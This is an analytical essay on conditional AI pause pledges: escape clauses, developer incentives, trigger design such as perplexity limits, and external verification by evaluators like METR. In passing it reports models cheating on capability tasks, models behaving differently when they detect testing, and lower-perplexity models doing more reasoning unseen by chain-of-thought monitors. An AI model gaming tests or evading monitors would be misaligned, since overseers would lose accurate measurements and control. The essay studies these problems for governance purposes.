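An escape clause needn't ruin a pledge. Suppose that a reckless rival is close in half of all crossings, and that a pause is then worth only 10 to the world. In the other half it is worth 100, so the average is still 55. If the pledge raises the chance of a pause by 0.35 in both situations, it is worth 5.8, as before. Now add an escape clause that the developer uses only when a reckless rival really is close, and suppose that the chance of a pause then falls back to the baseline. The pledge loses the pauses that did little good and is still worth

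0.3 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 100 ≈ 5.3

If pausing alone while a reckless rival was close did 10 units of harm, the escape clause would raise the pledge's value from 4.7 to 5.3. But if the developer also used the clause in half of the threshold crossings where no reckless rival was close, the value would fall to about 2.6. An outsider should therefore worry less about whether a pledge has an escape clause than about how easily the developer can invoke it without good cause.

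METR's duty of disclosure was sensible, because a company that has to tell its own government that its work is unsafe will think hard before claiming that a rival left it no choice. But the company can avoid the disclosure by amending its policy. Anthropic did so in February 2026, before it had declared a threshold crossing that would have raised the question of disclosure. Under its new policy, if it goes ahead with high-risk systems, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' in a Risk Report and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This information is useful, but publishing it is less embarrassing than admitting that its work is no longer safe.

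Karnofsky doubts that the admission would have achieved much anyway. He expects that nobody would do anything if a company used its escape clause, because the model would probably still be in the "grey zone", with its danger unproven. Many people imagine that it would cause productive public alarm. He now thinks METR's language overstated how much tests would reveal about the risks. He may be right about the public, but METR also meant its clause to inform the board and the authorities, who can act on weaker evidence than the public needs.

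Critics also dispute what Anthropic's old pledge meant. Karnofsky says he never saw getting responsible companies to slow down alone as part of the idea. Habryka replies in the comments on Karnofsky's post that if Anthropic's commitment had always depended on other companies adopting equivalent policies, the policy could have said so. He calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive. Anthropic's early statements partly support him. In 2023, it described its policy as a set of protocols that it was "unilaterally adopting". A company can adopt a policy alone without promising to pause alone, but few readers would have noticed the difference.

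### Which game are they playing?

Karnofsky strongly denies that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and says he doesn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. His reason is that some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

That reason alone doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, where each player also welcomes the other's lone pause. His argument works if he means the stronger claim that some companies would rather race than have everyone pause. Suppose one developer gets only 1 from a joint pause and still gets 2 from a joint race. It won't sign the contract described earlier, however well it's written. Game theorists call this *deadlock*. Somebody would have to change the payoffs. A government, for example, could fine the developer for racing or pay it to stop.

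In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic instead attributes the change to a "collective action problem", which suggests that developers would all do better if they could hold back together. This doesn't formally contradict Karnofsky, who was giving his personal views, but the two diagnoses call for different remedies, because a binding conditional agreement could solve a collective action problem but couldn't solve a deadlock without outside pressure.

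The public behaviour of the leading companies gives some support to the more hopeful view. Amodei has called for the industry to slow down together, OpenAI has argued for common standards, and Pachocki has proposed limits that all developers would share. Companies that say such things may well prefer a joint pause to a joint race. But a company that expects no agreement loses nothing by asking for one, and it can use the lack of an agreement to justify carrying on. A signed, binding promise that took effect when named rivals signed too would be much more convincing. A company that really wanted a joint pause would risk very little by signing first, because the promise would not bind it until those rivals signed.

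Karnofsky argues that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a mutual pause, and that rivals are more likely to accept a pause backed by regulation if they don't think they are about to win. This gives a safety-minded company a reason to stay ahead, but only if it does propose the pause. The leader has the most to lose from pausing and can easily put off the proposal.

The game may also differ between companies and between pauses. Two developers that have just been through a frightening incident could be in a stag hunt over a two-week halt but a prisoner's dilemma over a two-year one. A third company, further behind and short of money, may be in deadlock with both. An agreement that started with short pauses among the few companies most willing to join would test these possibilities without giving up much, as long as outsiders didn't catch up in the meantime.

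### Pauses agreed between companies and governments

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a system in which governments and AI developers would decide together when to slow down. Its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute, wrote that the world would benefit from having the option of a temporary pause. They compared the idea to international control of nuclear weapons and suggested that rival companies might check on each other. According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic planned to meet policymakers and other developers over the following months and to publish the results.

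Clark and Favaro were asking for the means to pause, not an immediate pause. They wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever carries on while others pause could inherit the lead. In the terms used above, they think that racing alone has a payoff of 5 and that nobody may notice. If so, a pause will require strong checks and penalties, not just friendly statements from every company. Four months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its own promise to pause, so it was asking for a collective version of something it no longer offered alone. That is consistent if the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, but it probably didn't help Anthropic persuade sceptics.

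A more detailed proposal is the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory has promoted since 2024. Countries that signed would agree to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders if AI came too close to escaping human control. Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten set out a version in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Developers who used more than a certain amount of computing power to train models would face audits of the models, their security and the company's management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable.

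The treaty would improve on company pledges by binding a developer and its domestic rivals at the same time, which would remove the main excuse for carrying on. The company that built a model would also no longer be the one to decide whether it is too dangerous. But an institute could face the same pressure that Karnofsky felt inside Anthropic if its government badly wanted its national champion to win.

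The hardest problem is getting the United States and China to take part. An agreement among American companies, even one enforced by American courts, doesn't bind a Chinese developer. Chinese companies did join the voluntary promises made in Seoul in 2024, but a binding pause would need both governments, and no court could enforce a contract between them. Each would have to rely on its ability to detect cheating by the other and resume its own work in response. The country that was ahead might also see a joint pause as giving up its lead, while the one behind might see it as making that lead permanent.

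Politics has made this harder. When Anthropic loosened its pledge in February 2026, it said policy had shifted from safety towards competitiveness and economic growth. A government that sees AI mainly as a contest with another country will probably value racing alone at more than 4, whatever the companies think.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry suggest that an agreement could also shorten the pause itself. For the most capable models, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to resist theft by the strongest attackers that are *not* bound by a credible safety regime. Members of the regime wouldn't have to count as threats to one another's models. Karnofsky thought it might take a pause of several years to achieve protection against hostile states. If the most capable states joined a regime that everyone could trust, developers would need less protection before they could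 safely resume. That condition would be hard to meet, since a state could sign and keep stealing.

Habryka, by contrast, concludes from the failure of company pledges that conditional promises were a huge waste of effort. He thinks governments have shown less interest in rules that apply only after a dangerous capability appears than in direct limits, such as a cap on the computing power used for training. He wants people to campaign for limits that take effect immediately. A direct limit avoids the argument over whether a model has crossed a threshold, but a country that capped its own developers would still want to know that the other country had done the same. Governments could make that limit conditional too, and bring it into force only when both had signed.

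## Choosing the trigger

A good trigger would track danger closely, fire early and leave the developer little room to manipulate it, but no kind of trigger does well on all three. A cap on computing power, for example, is easy to check against a developer's records, but computing power is less closely tied to danger than what the model can do.

### From computing power to dates

A trigger based on training compute can fire earliest, because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) note that compute thresholds are common in policy frameworks but have significant limitations.

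A limit on training compute becomes less strict as developers find ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, after two years a model trained just under the limit would match one that had originally needed nine times as much. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thinks efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research, and who therefore prefers a limit based on *prediction loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's proposal for such a limit comes up below.

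Capability tests measure something closer to the danger itself. Karnofsky's 2024 sketch of possible triggers gives criteria for choosing the capability. It should be one that might appear fairly soon, with a plausible account of how it leads to harm. Without strong safeguards, it should bring a real chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. One of his six candidates is a dramatic fall in the cost of professional persuasion, which a tester could measure in votes changed per dollar.

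Most tests are much easier than the dangerous task itself. For example, a company might ask a model questions about chemical weapons. A model that does badly is probably far from being able to guide an amateur through making one, but a model that does well may be far from it too.

Karnofsky therefore wants developers to describe a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. The model might have to walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Developers could then design tests that are easier to run, covering skills the model would need to pass the limit eval. A model that passed the limit eval might still lack the dangerous ability in the real world, but developers would have no practical way left to find out. Karnofsky thinks they should then act as if there is a strong possibility that the model has the ability.

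Some policies rely instead on an overall judgement of risk, which combines test results with what the developer knows about its safeguards and users. This judgement can cover dangers that nobody wrote a test for, but it is also the easiest trigger to distort, because the developer's staff feel the pressure described earlier at every step of the assessment.

An incident, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, is harder to explain away, but it comes after at least some of the damage. Whether this matters depends on the danger. Karnofsky left fraud off his list because banks would probably respond to the first AI-assisted frauds with better detection, before the losses became too large. An incident trigger would work tolerably well for fraud, but it would be useless for a weapon that might kill millions the first time someone used it.

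A trigger can also be a date, or a fixed wait after each new model, like the 14 days Anthropic is trying out. Dates hardly track danger, but the developer can't argue about whether one has arrived. In the comments on Davidmanheim's LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman ranks delays before deployment second to compute caps as a way of slowing AI development. He thinks targeting the most capable or risky models is a mistake, because research continues in the meantime and the developer keeps accumulating better methods.

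| Trigger | How closely it tracks danger | When it fires | How a developer could bend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely, and less so each year | Before or during training | Use more efficient methods |
| Prediction loss | Loosely, because later training can add abilities | During the first stage of training | Choose the data or the way of counting |
| Capability tests | Fairly closely, if the tests are hard enough | Once there is a model to test | Test late or half-heartedly |
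| Overall risk judgement | Closely, if the assessors are honest | When the assessors decide | Prefer the convenient reading |
| Incidents | Closely, for harms that start small | After some damage | Keep quiet, or call the incident minor |
| Dates | Hardly at all | On schedule | Redefine which models count |

### Safety margins

A *safety margin* makes a trigger fire before a model becomes dangerous. Newman and colleagues recommend wide margins because the risks are so uncertain. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a sixfold margin and a fourfold gap between tests. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could advance at most fourfold by the next, so Anthropic would still catch it in time.

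A fixed margin runs out sooner when progress speeds up. At Anthropic's estimate of the average pace from 2018 to 2024, a sixfold margin lasts about six months. At the thousandfold yearly growth that Anthropic later chose as a threshold, it lasts about three.

A developer can build the margin into the test instead. Anyone can download and modify gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI had to consider what an attacker might turn it into. *gpt oss* describes how OpenAI trained a version to do as well as possible on biological, chemical and cyber tasks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version didn't reach the High level, so the ordinary model was presumably further below it. This margin lasts only until somebody finds a better way to train the model than OpenAI did.

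Google uses two stages, an early warning and a critical level. In 2025, it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. It thought that a revision in the next few months might reach the critical level, and said it had accelerated its work on safeguards. Developers can tolerate quite frequent false alarms at the first stage because an early warning doesn't require them to stop anything.

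### Misses and false alarms

A pause is more disruptive, so a trigger that often fires by mistake can do more harm than good. The running example has not yet included mistaken pauses. Suppose each one leaves the world 20 units worse off, because people have to do without a safe model.

In this example, an early trigger fires in 95 percent of crossings, but also in 10 percent of the two-year periods without a crossing. A late trigger fires in only 50 percent of crossings and misfires in 1 percent of the other periods. If a trigger misses a crossing, the developer pauses with the baseline probability of 0.2, as if it had made no pledge. The example assumes that the developer always pauses after a false alarm.

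With weak adherence (0.9 after mild crossings and 0.2 after severe ones), the pledge was worth 1.05 when the trigger caught every crossing. The early trigger keeps 95 percent of that value, or about 1.0, but its false alarms in 70 of the 700 quiet histories subtract 0.07 × 20 = 1.4. The late trigger reduces the pledge's value to about 0.53, but its false alarms subtract only 0.14.

Now suppose that the developer would pause after 60 percent of severe crossings instead of 20 percent. With every crossing caught, the pledge would be worth

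0.3 × (0.5 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 100) = 7.05

and the false alarms cost the same as before.

| | Early trigger | Late trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Share of crossings caught | 95% | 50% |
| False alarms in periods without a crossing | 10% | 1% |
| Pledge's value if the chance of a pause in severe cases is 0.2 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Pledge's value if that chance is 0.6 | 5.3 | 3.4 |

The better trigger depends on whether the developer will keep its pledge. If the developer pauses when nothing is wrong but ignores the trigger in severe cases, an early trigger causes unnecessary pauses and brings few of the benefits. The early trigger is better when the chance of a pause in severe cases is above about 0.32. Lowering a weak pledge's threshold to make it safer could therefore make it worse, unless someone also finds a way to make the developer keep it.

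The late trigger is the better choice when crossings are rare. In the example, the early trigger fires in 355 of the thousand histories, correctly in 285 of them. If the chance of a crossing were 0.03 instead of 0.3, more than three-quarters of the early trigger's alarms would be false. Even with the stronger adherence, the early trigger would then have a value of about −1.3, and the late one about 0.2.

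A developer can reduce the loss from a needless pause by finding out quickly that the alarm was false. If the loss were only 2 units because the pause lasted a week or two, the early trigger would be worth about +0.9 even with weak adherence. Anthropic's original plan to pause and study a model after a warning had this advantage, if the study could determine whether the warning was false.

A trigger's value also depends on which crossings it misses. With the stronger adherence, the late trigger is worth 3.4 if it catches half of the severe crossings and half of the mild ones. If it caught all the severe crossings and none of the mild ones, it would be worth 5.9, more than the early trigger. If it caught only the mild ones, it would be worth 0.9. If a developer publishes only a single detection rate for its tests, outsiders can't tell these cases apart. The example also overstates the value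 of late triggers, because a pause that begins later probably does less good.

### The grey zone

Tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a pledge needs a rule for that situation. The developer might promise to pause when somebody shows that the model is dangerous, or to pause when it can no longer show that the model is safe. These promises have the same effect in clear cases but differ in Karnofsky's "grey zone", where the evidence supports neither conclusion. He expects developers to be there for a long time. Pachocki gives a reason to agree in an essay that OpenAI published in September 2026. He writes that as AI surpasses people in more and more respects, it becomes harder to know exactly how capable it is.

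The example's figures suggest where to draw the line. If the evidence gives a probability q that a model has crossed the threshold, a pause gains 55 if it has and loses 20 if it hasn't. Pausing is better when

55q > 20(1 − q)

which means when q is above about 0.27. Suppose that showing danger requires a q of at least 0.9 and showing safety requires one below 0.05. Both rules then go wrong in part of the grey zone. At a q of 0.5, a developer that waits for proof of danger carries on, although a pause would gain 17.5 units on average. At a q of 0.1, a developer that has to prove safety must pause, and loses 12.5.

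The break-even point is lower for a severe crossing (0.17) and higher for a mild one (0.67). It also rises with the length of the pause. A pause that ends only when somebody can prove safety might last for years. If a needless pause lost 200 units and a justified one still gained 55, pausing would make sense only if q were above 0.78. This example understates the value of long pauses, which should also gain more when they are justified. Still, it helps to explain why someone as worried as Karnofsky can object to a long pause in the grey zone. He also thinks others would mostly see a company that paused there on its own as crying wolf.

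The choice of rule also affects how hard the developer looks for danger. If a developer has to pause only when there is proof of danger, it benefits from testing as little as it can. A developer that has to prove safety needs to run tests, though it may prefer tests of dangerous capabilities that are too hard for its model to pass.

Anthropic in effect applied the stricter rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels, as a precaution. Newman and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding of "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway".

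Anthropic's later efforts to find out how real the danger was included a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, whose results were not out when Karnofsky wrote *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would reach before they had imposed a serious risk on anyone, but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

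Nobody knows whether the ASL-3 activation was a false alarm. Anthropic could tolerate that uncertainty because it responded by adding safeguards and continuing to sell the model. Karnofsky thinks the activation was also useful because it led Anthropic to write a report for its board and the public on why its safeguards met the standard. Compiling the report exposed the safeguards' weakest points. When staff later proposed to relax a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

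In the other main example, OpenAI held back some work on its Astra model when it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks, before making a formal finding.

OpenAI went from this doubt to designating Astra as Critical in 25 days, while Anthropic was still unsure after nine months. The companies may differ in how willing they are to reach an unwelcome conclusion, but the dangers also differ in how easily they can be tested. A developer can test hacking directly by having a model attack copies of real software in a closed system. For biological weapons it has to rely on indirect evidence, because it can't let amateurs build one to find out whether the model's advice was good enough. If this explains the gap, pledges about biological weapons need a rule for unclear evidence much more than pledges about hacking do.

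### Unstable measurements

Even a numerical trigger can depend on a judgement. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270, depending on whether attempts in which the model had cheated counted as failures or successes.

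Suppose a developer had promised to pause at 40 hours, about a working week. The same test results would put the model well below that limit or almost seven times above it, depending on whether cheating counts as success. Both scoring rules are defensible. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but cheating well may itself take worrying skills. A pledge that uses such a number should fix the scoring rule before anyone sees the results, because afterwards the developer will know which rule lets it avoid pausing.

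Models may also behave differently when they can tell someone is testing them, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects this awareness to increase.

### Limits based on perplexity

Pachocki's proposal for common limits would reduce the reliance on such tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki argues that prompting and later training mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a huge amount of data. Measuring how well a model predicts should therefore show progress that no particular test was designed to detect.

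A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 if the model was certain and right, and it grows as p falls. The average loss over a text is called the *log-perplexity*, or cross-entropy loss, and

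perplexity = e^(average loss)

If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its losses are about 0.69 and 1.39. The average is 1.04, so the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice among about 2.8 equally likely tokens.

OpenAI published its own scores to support the argument. GPT-3.5, with a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's main test set, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written step-by-step reasoning. According to Free Press Journal, a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking answers to OpenAI's open mathematics problems. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where perplexity is about 2. He doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could bring rapid advances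 in this first stage of training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring methods can improve.

Pachocki suggests that one milestone for going past the first limit could be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. But *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it might take effect. He also wants to base the limits on perplexity and "other measurements", which he doesn't specify.

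Perplexity is a doubtful measure of danger. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart. Between 2023 and late 2025, OpenAI made nearly all its progress in later stages of training and in teaching models to reason. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have permitted almost all of that progress. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges weaknesses in the measure, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model drastically more capable without lowering its perplexity.

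Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives the best estimate of how much a limit would miss. He scored reasoning models whose weights anyone can download on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose about 52 percent as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). The type of text he used to calculate perplexity made little difference.

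If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it is. Companies that could no longer improve the first stage of training would also put more effort into the later stages, so the slowdown might be smaller.

Pachocki also admits that nobody knows the lowest perplexity a model could reach, since some text is unpredictable. As models approach that minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in ability. Evenly spaced limits would then allow larger and larger gains between pauses.

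Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage. If one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.77. A common limit that ignored this difference would stop the second model long before the first. Microsoft's AI chief has also objected that the companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

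OpenAI staff replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment wouldn't be hard. The adjustment does seem easy, since one could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim complains that a rival shouldn't have to explain why a rule must change to be fair. The companies would also need to agree on a sample of text that none of them had trained on.

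A developer close to the limit would want its model's score to look worse, which is unusual for a measure of quality. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to raise perplexity while barely affecting the abilities that matter. For instance, a company might exclude the training data that most resembles the test sample. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks the measure is otherwise harder to game than most alternatives. Both think a limit that covers only the first stage of training is inadequate.

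Perplexity seems to track one danger quite well. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can reliably do more work without writing out their reasoning. A monitor that reads the written reasoning would then miss more of what the model does. Pachocki's milestone is supposed to solve this problem, so his trigger fits its release condition better than the other objections suggest. Perplexity would be a poor trigger for a pledge about biological weapons.

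Stein-Perlman doubts that the release condition could ever work, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and he thinks a method is unlikely to be found soon. If he is right, developers would reach the limit and either stay there indefinitely or find a reason to move it.

Another part of Pachocki's proposal would be easier to carry out. He wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, on how to evaluate them and how to attack one another's arguments that they are safe. Perplexity would then trigger the hardest tests rather than a pause. Even a rough measure of danger could serve that purpose, because a false alarm would lead only to some extra testing.

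## Verifying the trigger and the pause

Even a well-chosen trigger does little good if only the developer knows whether it has fired. *Verification* means checking by someone outside the developer. For a pledge to pause, an inspector has to find out whether a model has crossed the threshold, whether the developer has actually paused, and whether the work has moved somewhere the pledge doesn't cover.

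### Three things to check

To check whether a model has crossed the capability threshold, an inspector has to test it, or at least see the developer's results and the data behind them. The inspector must then judge how dangerous the model is, which nobody can do with confidence in borderline cases.

Checking a pause takes less judgement than checking the trigger, because the only question is whether a training run is going on, and the evidence is in the records of what the company's chips were doing. But a team that is good at testing models may not know how to read those records, and a company may allow model testing but not share its chip records, or the reverse.

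Displaced work is the easiest to miss, because the developer doesn't have to lie about it. During a pause, a developer can reassign engineers and chips to smaller training runs or to further training of an existing model, or move work to a rented data centre. OpenAI's August pause covered only some training, and Anthropic's six-week delay covers only pre-training. An inspector could confirm that both companies did what they announced and still not know whether either had slowed down.

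A pledge to delay a *release* does not restrict models that only employees use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable one said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, though this is very loose evidence. Outsiders can examine internal use if companies let them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which looked at the risks from AI agents inside the companies.

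### How good the checking must be

Suppose a developer has crossed the threshold and its pledge requires a pause. If it hides the crossing successfully, it gains G, the profit and position it would have lost by pausing. If an inspector catches it, it has to pause after all and also loses F, in fines and lost trust. Let d be the chance that the inspector catches it. The developer's expected gain from hiding is

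(1 − d) × G − d × F

Honesty counts as 0 on this scale, so it pays when d × F is at least (1 − d) × G, which means

d ≥ G / (G + F)

If F is 10, the chance of detection must be at least 50 percent when G is 10, and at least 90 percent when G is 90. Checks that keep a developer honest about this year's model may therefore fail for a more valuable model next year, even if the inspectors are just as good.

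A larger penalty can make up for weaker detection. With G at 90, raising F from 10 to 90 lowers the chance of detection needed from 90 to 50 percent, and raising F to 810 lowers that chance to 10 percent. The economist Gary Becker made a similar point about crime in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Relying on larger penalties is tempting for AI because inspectors are scarce and fines are easy to write into law.

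But very large penalties have problems besides the limit that bankruptcy sets. A government may hesitate to ruin its leading AI developer over a disputed test. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly accuse 5 percent of honest developers, a penalty of 810 units costs an honest developer 40.5 units on average. A pledge earns only 4 units of goodwill in the running example, so no company would make one on those terms.

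A penalty can also become too small over time. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States might convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The paper points out that a cost that looks large today may be trivial compared with what a country could gain once it has such AI, and that a sum of money may matter less if AI makes everyone much richer. A fine for hiding a threshold crossing has the same weakness. The paper adds that a government's intentions can change as its people change, or as power comes within reach. The same can happen at a company, so an inspector who finds it sincere this year has reason to check again next year.

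Better detection isn't enough either. The formula assumes that a developer has to stop once caught. If the developer can pay F and carry on, hiding brings G − d × F, and it stops being profitable only when d is at least G / F.

| Gain from hiding (G), with F at 10 | Detection needed if a caught developer must stop | Detection needed if it may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
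| 90 | 90% | No level is enough |

In the bottom row, even an inspector who catches every violation deters nobody unless someone can then make the developer stop. Most checks on AI companies lack that power.

### Anthropic's threshold from the outside

The best test so far of outside checking concerns Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a model that could compress two years of progress into one. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a sentence from the private version of the report: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

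In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall.

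This doesn't show that Anthropic hid a crossing. Nobody can measure the pace of research well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's best guess for October was a doubling, and it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. But the public report was firmer than the private one supported, and the difference favoured Anthropic. Karnofsky expected honest reporting to become easier once a declaration no longer meant a pause, and the private report fits that expectation better than the public one does.

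Anthropic then changed its finding. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez reports that the company said in its latest stock-market filing that it has crossed the line, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The company said only that it was evaluating the implications. METR's work may have hastened the declaration, though Anthropic had already promised its own analysis. Anthropic made the declaration after withdrawing the pledge that would have made it burdensome.

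The check was also slow. METR's review covered the models of 15 July and appeared 16 weeks later. By then, Anthropic had finished training two more models. If the threshold had triggered a pause, the public would not have heard that one might be due until most of the time in which it could have helped had passed.

### When Anthropic must have a review

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic has judged that a model covered by the report is past the AI research threshold and the public version leaves out a lot. GovAI calls these conditions narrow. They don't require a review when Anthropic wrongly decides that a model has not crossed the threshold. In practice Anthropic has gone further, since METR reviewed parts of its reports before Anthropic had declared any crossing.

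Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its policy sets sensible standards for the reviewer. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company, its staff can't have close personal relationships there, and it shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for its income and reputation. The reviewer receives an almost unredacted report and may publicly criticise its reasoning and redactions.

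The reviewer can't stop anything. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. They may decide before the review arrives, because Anthropic asks for the review within 30 days and has said only that it will try to get reviews finished before the board looks at a report.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim. Anthropic planned changes to its public report, and METR (2026) published an updated review that anticipated them. The unfavorable finding gave the public a better argument, but the correction applied only to the report and not to the models.

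Two other parts of the policy could help catch a dishonest declaration. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, though not whether the results were safe. Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular staff, who can report violations anonymously. If the company lied about crossing a threshold, many of the people who built the model could recognize the lie and report it. That is probably a stronger safeguard than the annual review, although many of those people presumably own shares, which would give them a financial reason to stay quiet.

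### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could check all three things because they could talk to engineers and notice what a company had left out of its report.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping this promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) said the company had begun to give METR such access. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR may publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information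 and model architecture details, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These terms address a complaint from researchers and evaluators, reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, that AI companies could control supposedly independent reviews by restricting publication and access. Earlier terms were much more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal report when they wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but reviewers who know about a veto may write more cautiously. It is too early to say how the new terms will work, because METR's November study of AI research fell under a separate agreement that let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

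Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably end the arrangement. It compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors in the largest banks, but a bank can't send its inspectors away, and they work for an authority that can order the bank to change.

METR is at least financially independent. Donations fund it, and it takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's other embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of tie in an open letter.

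OpenAI's version is much narrower. On 16 November, it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are credible choices, but each has a fixed project. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer. Transluce gets six weeks and can't tell the public what it finds about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

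In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the projects but concludes that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the check that matters most for a conditional pledge. Mikita Balesni, who had recently left OpenAI's safety staff, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access and getting no good answer from colleagues about why they needed to, given what Altman had promised.

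Some of Apollo's terms are worth copying. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

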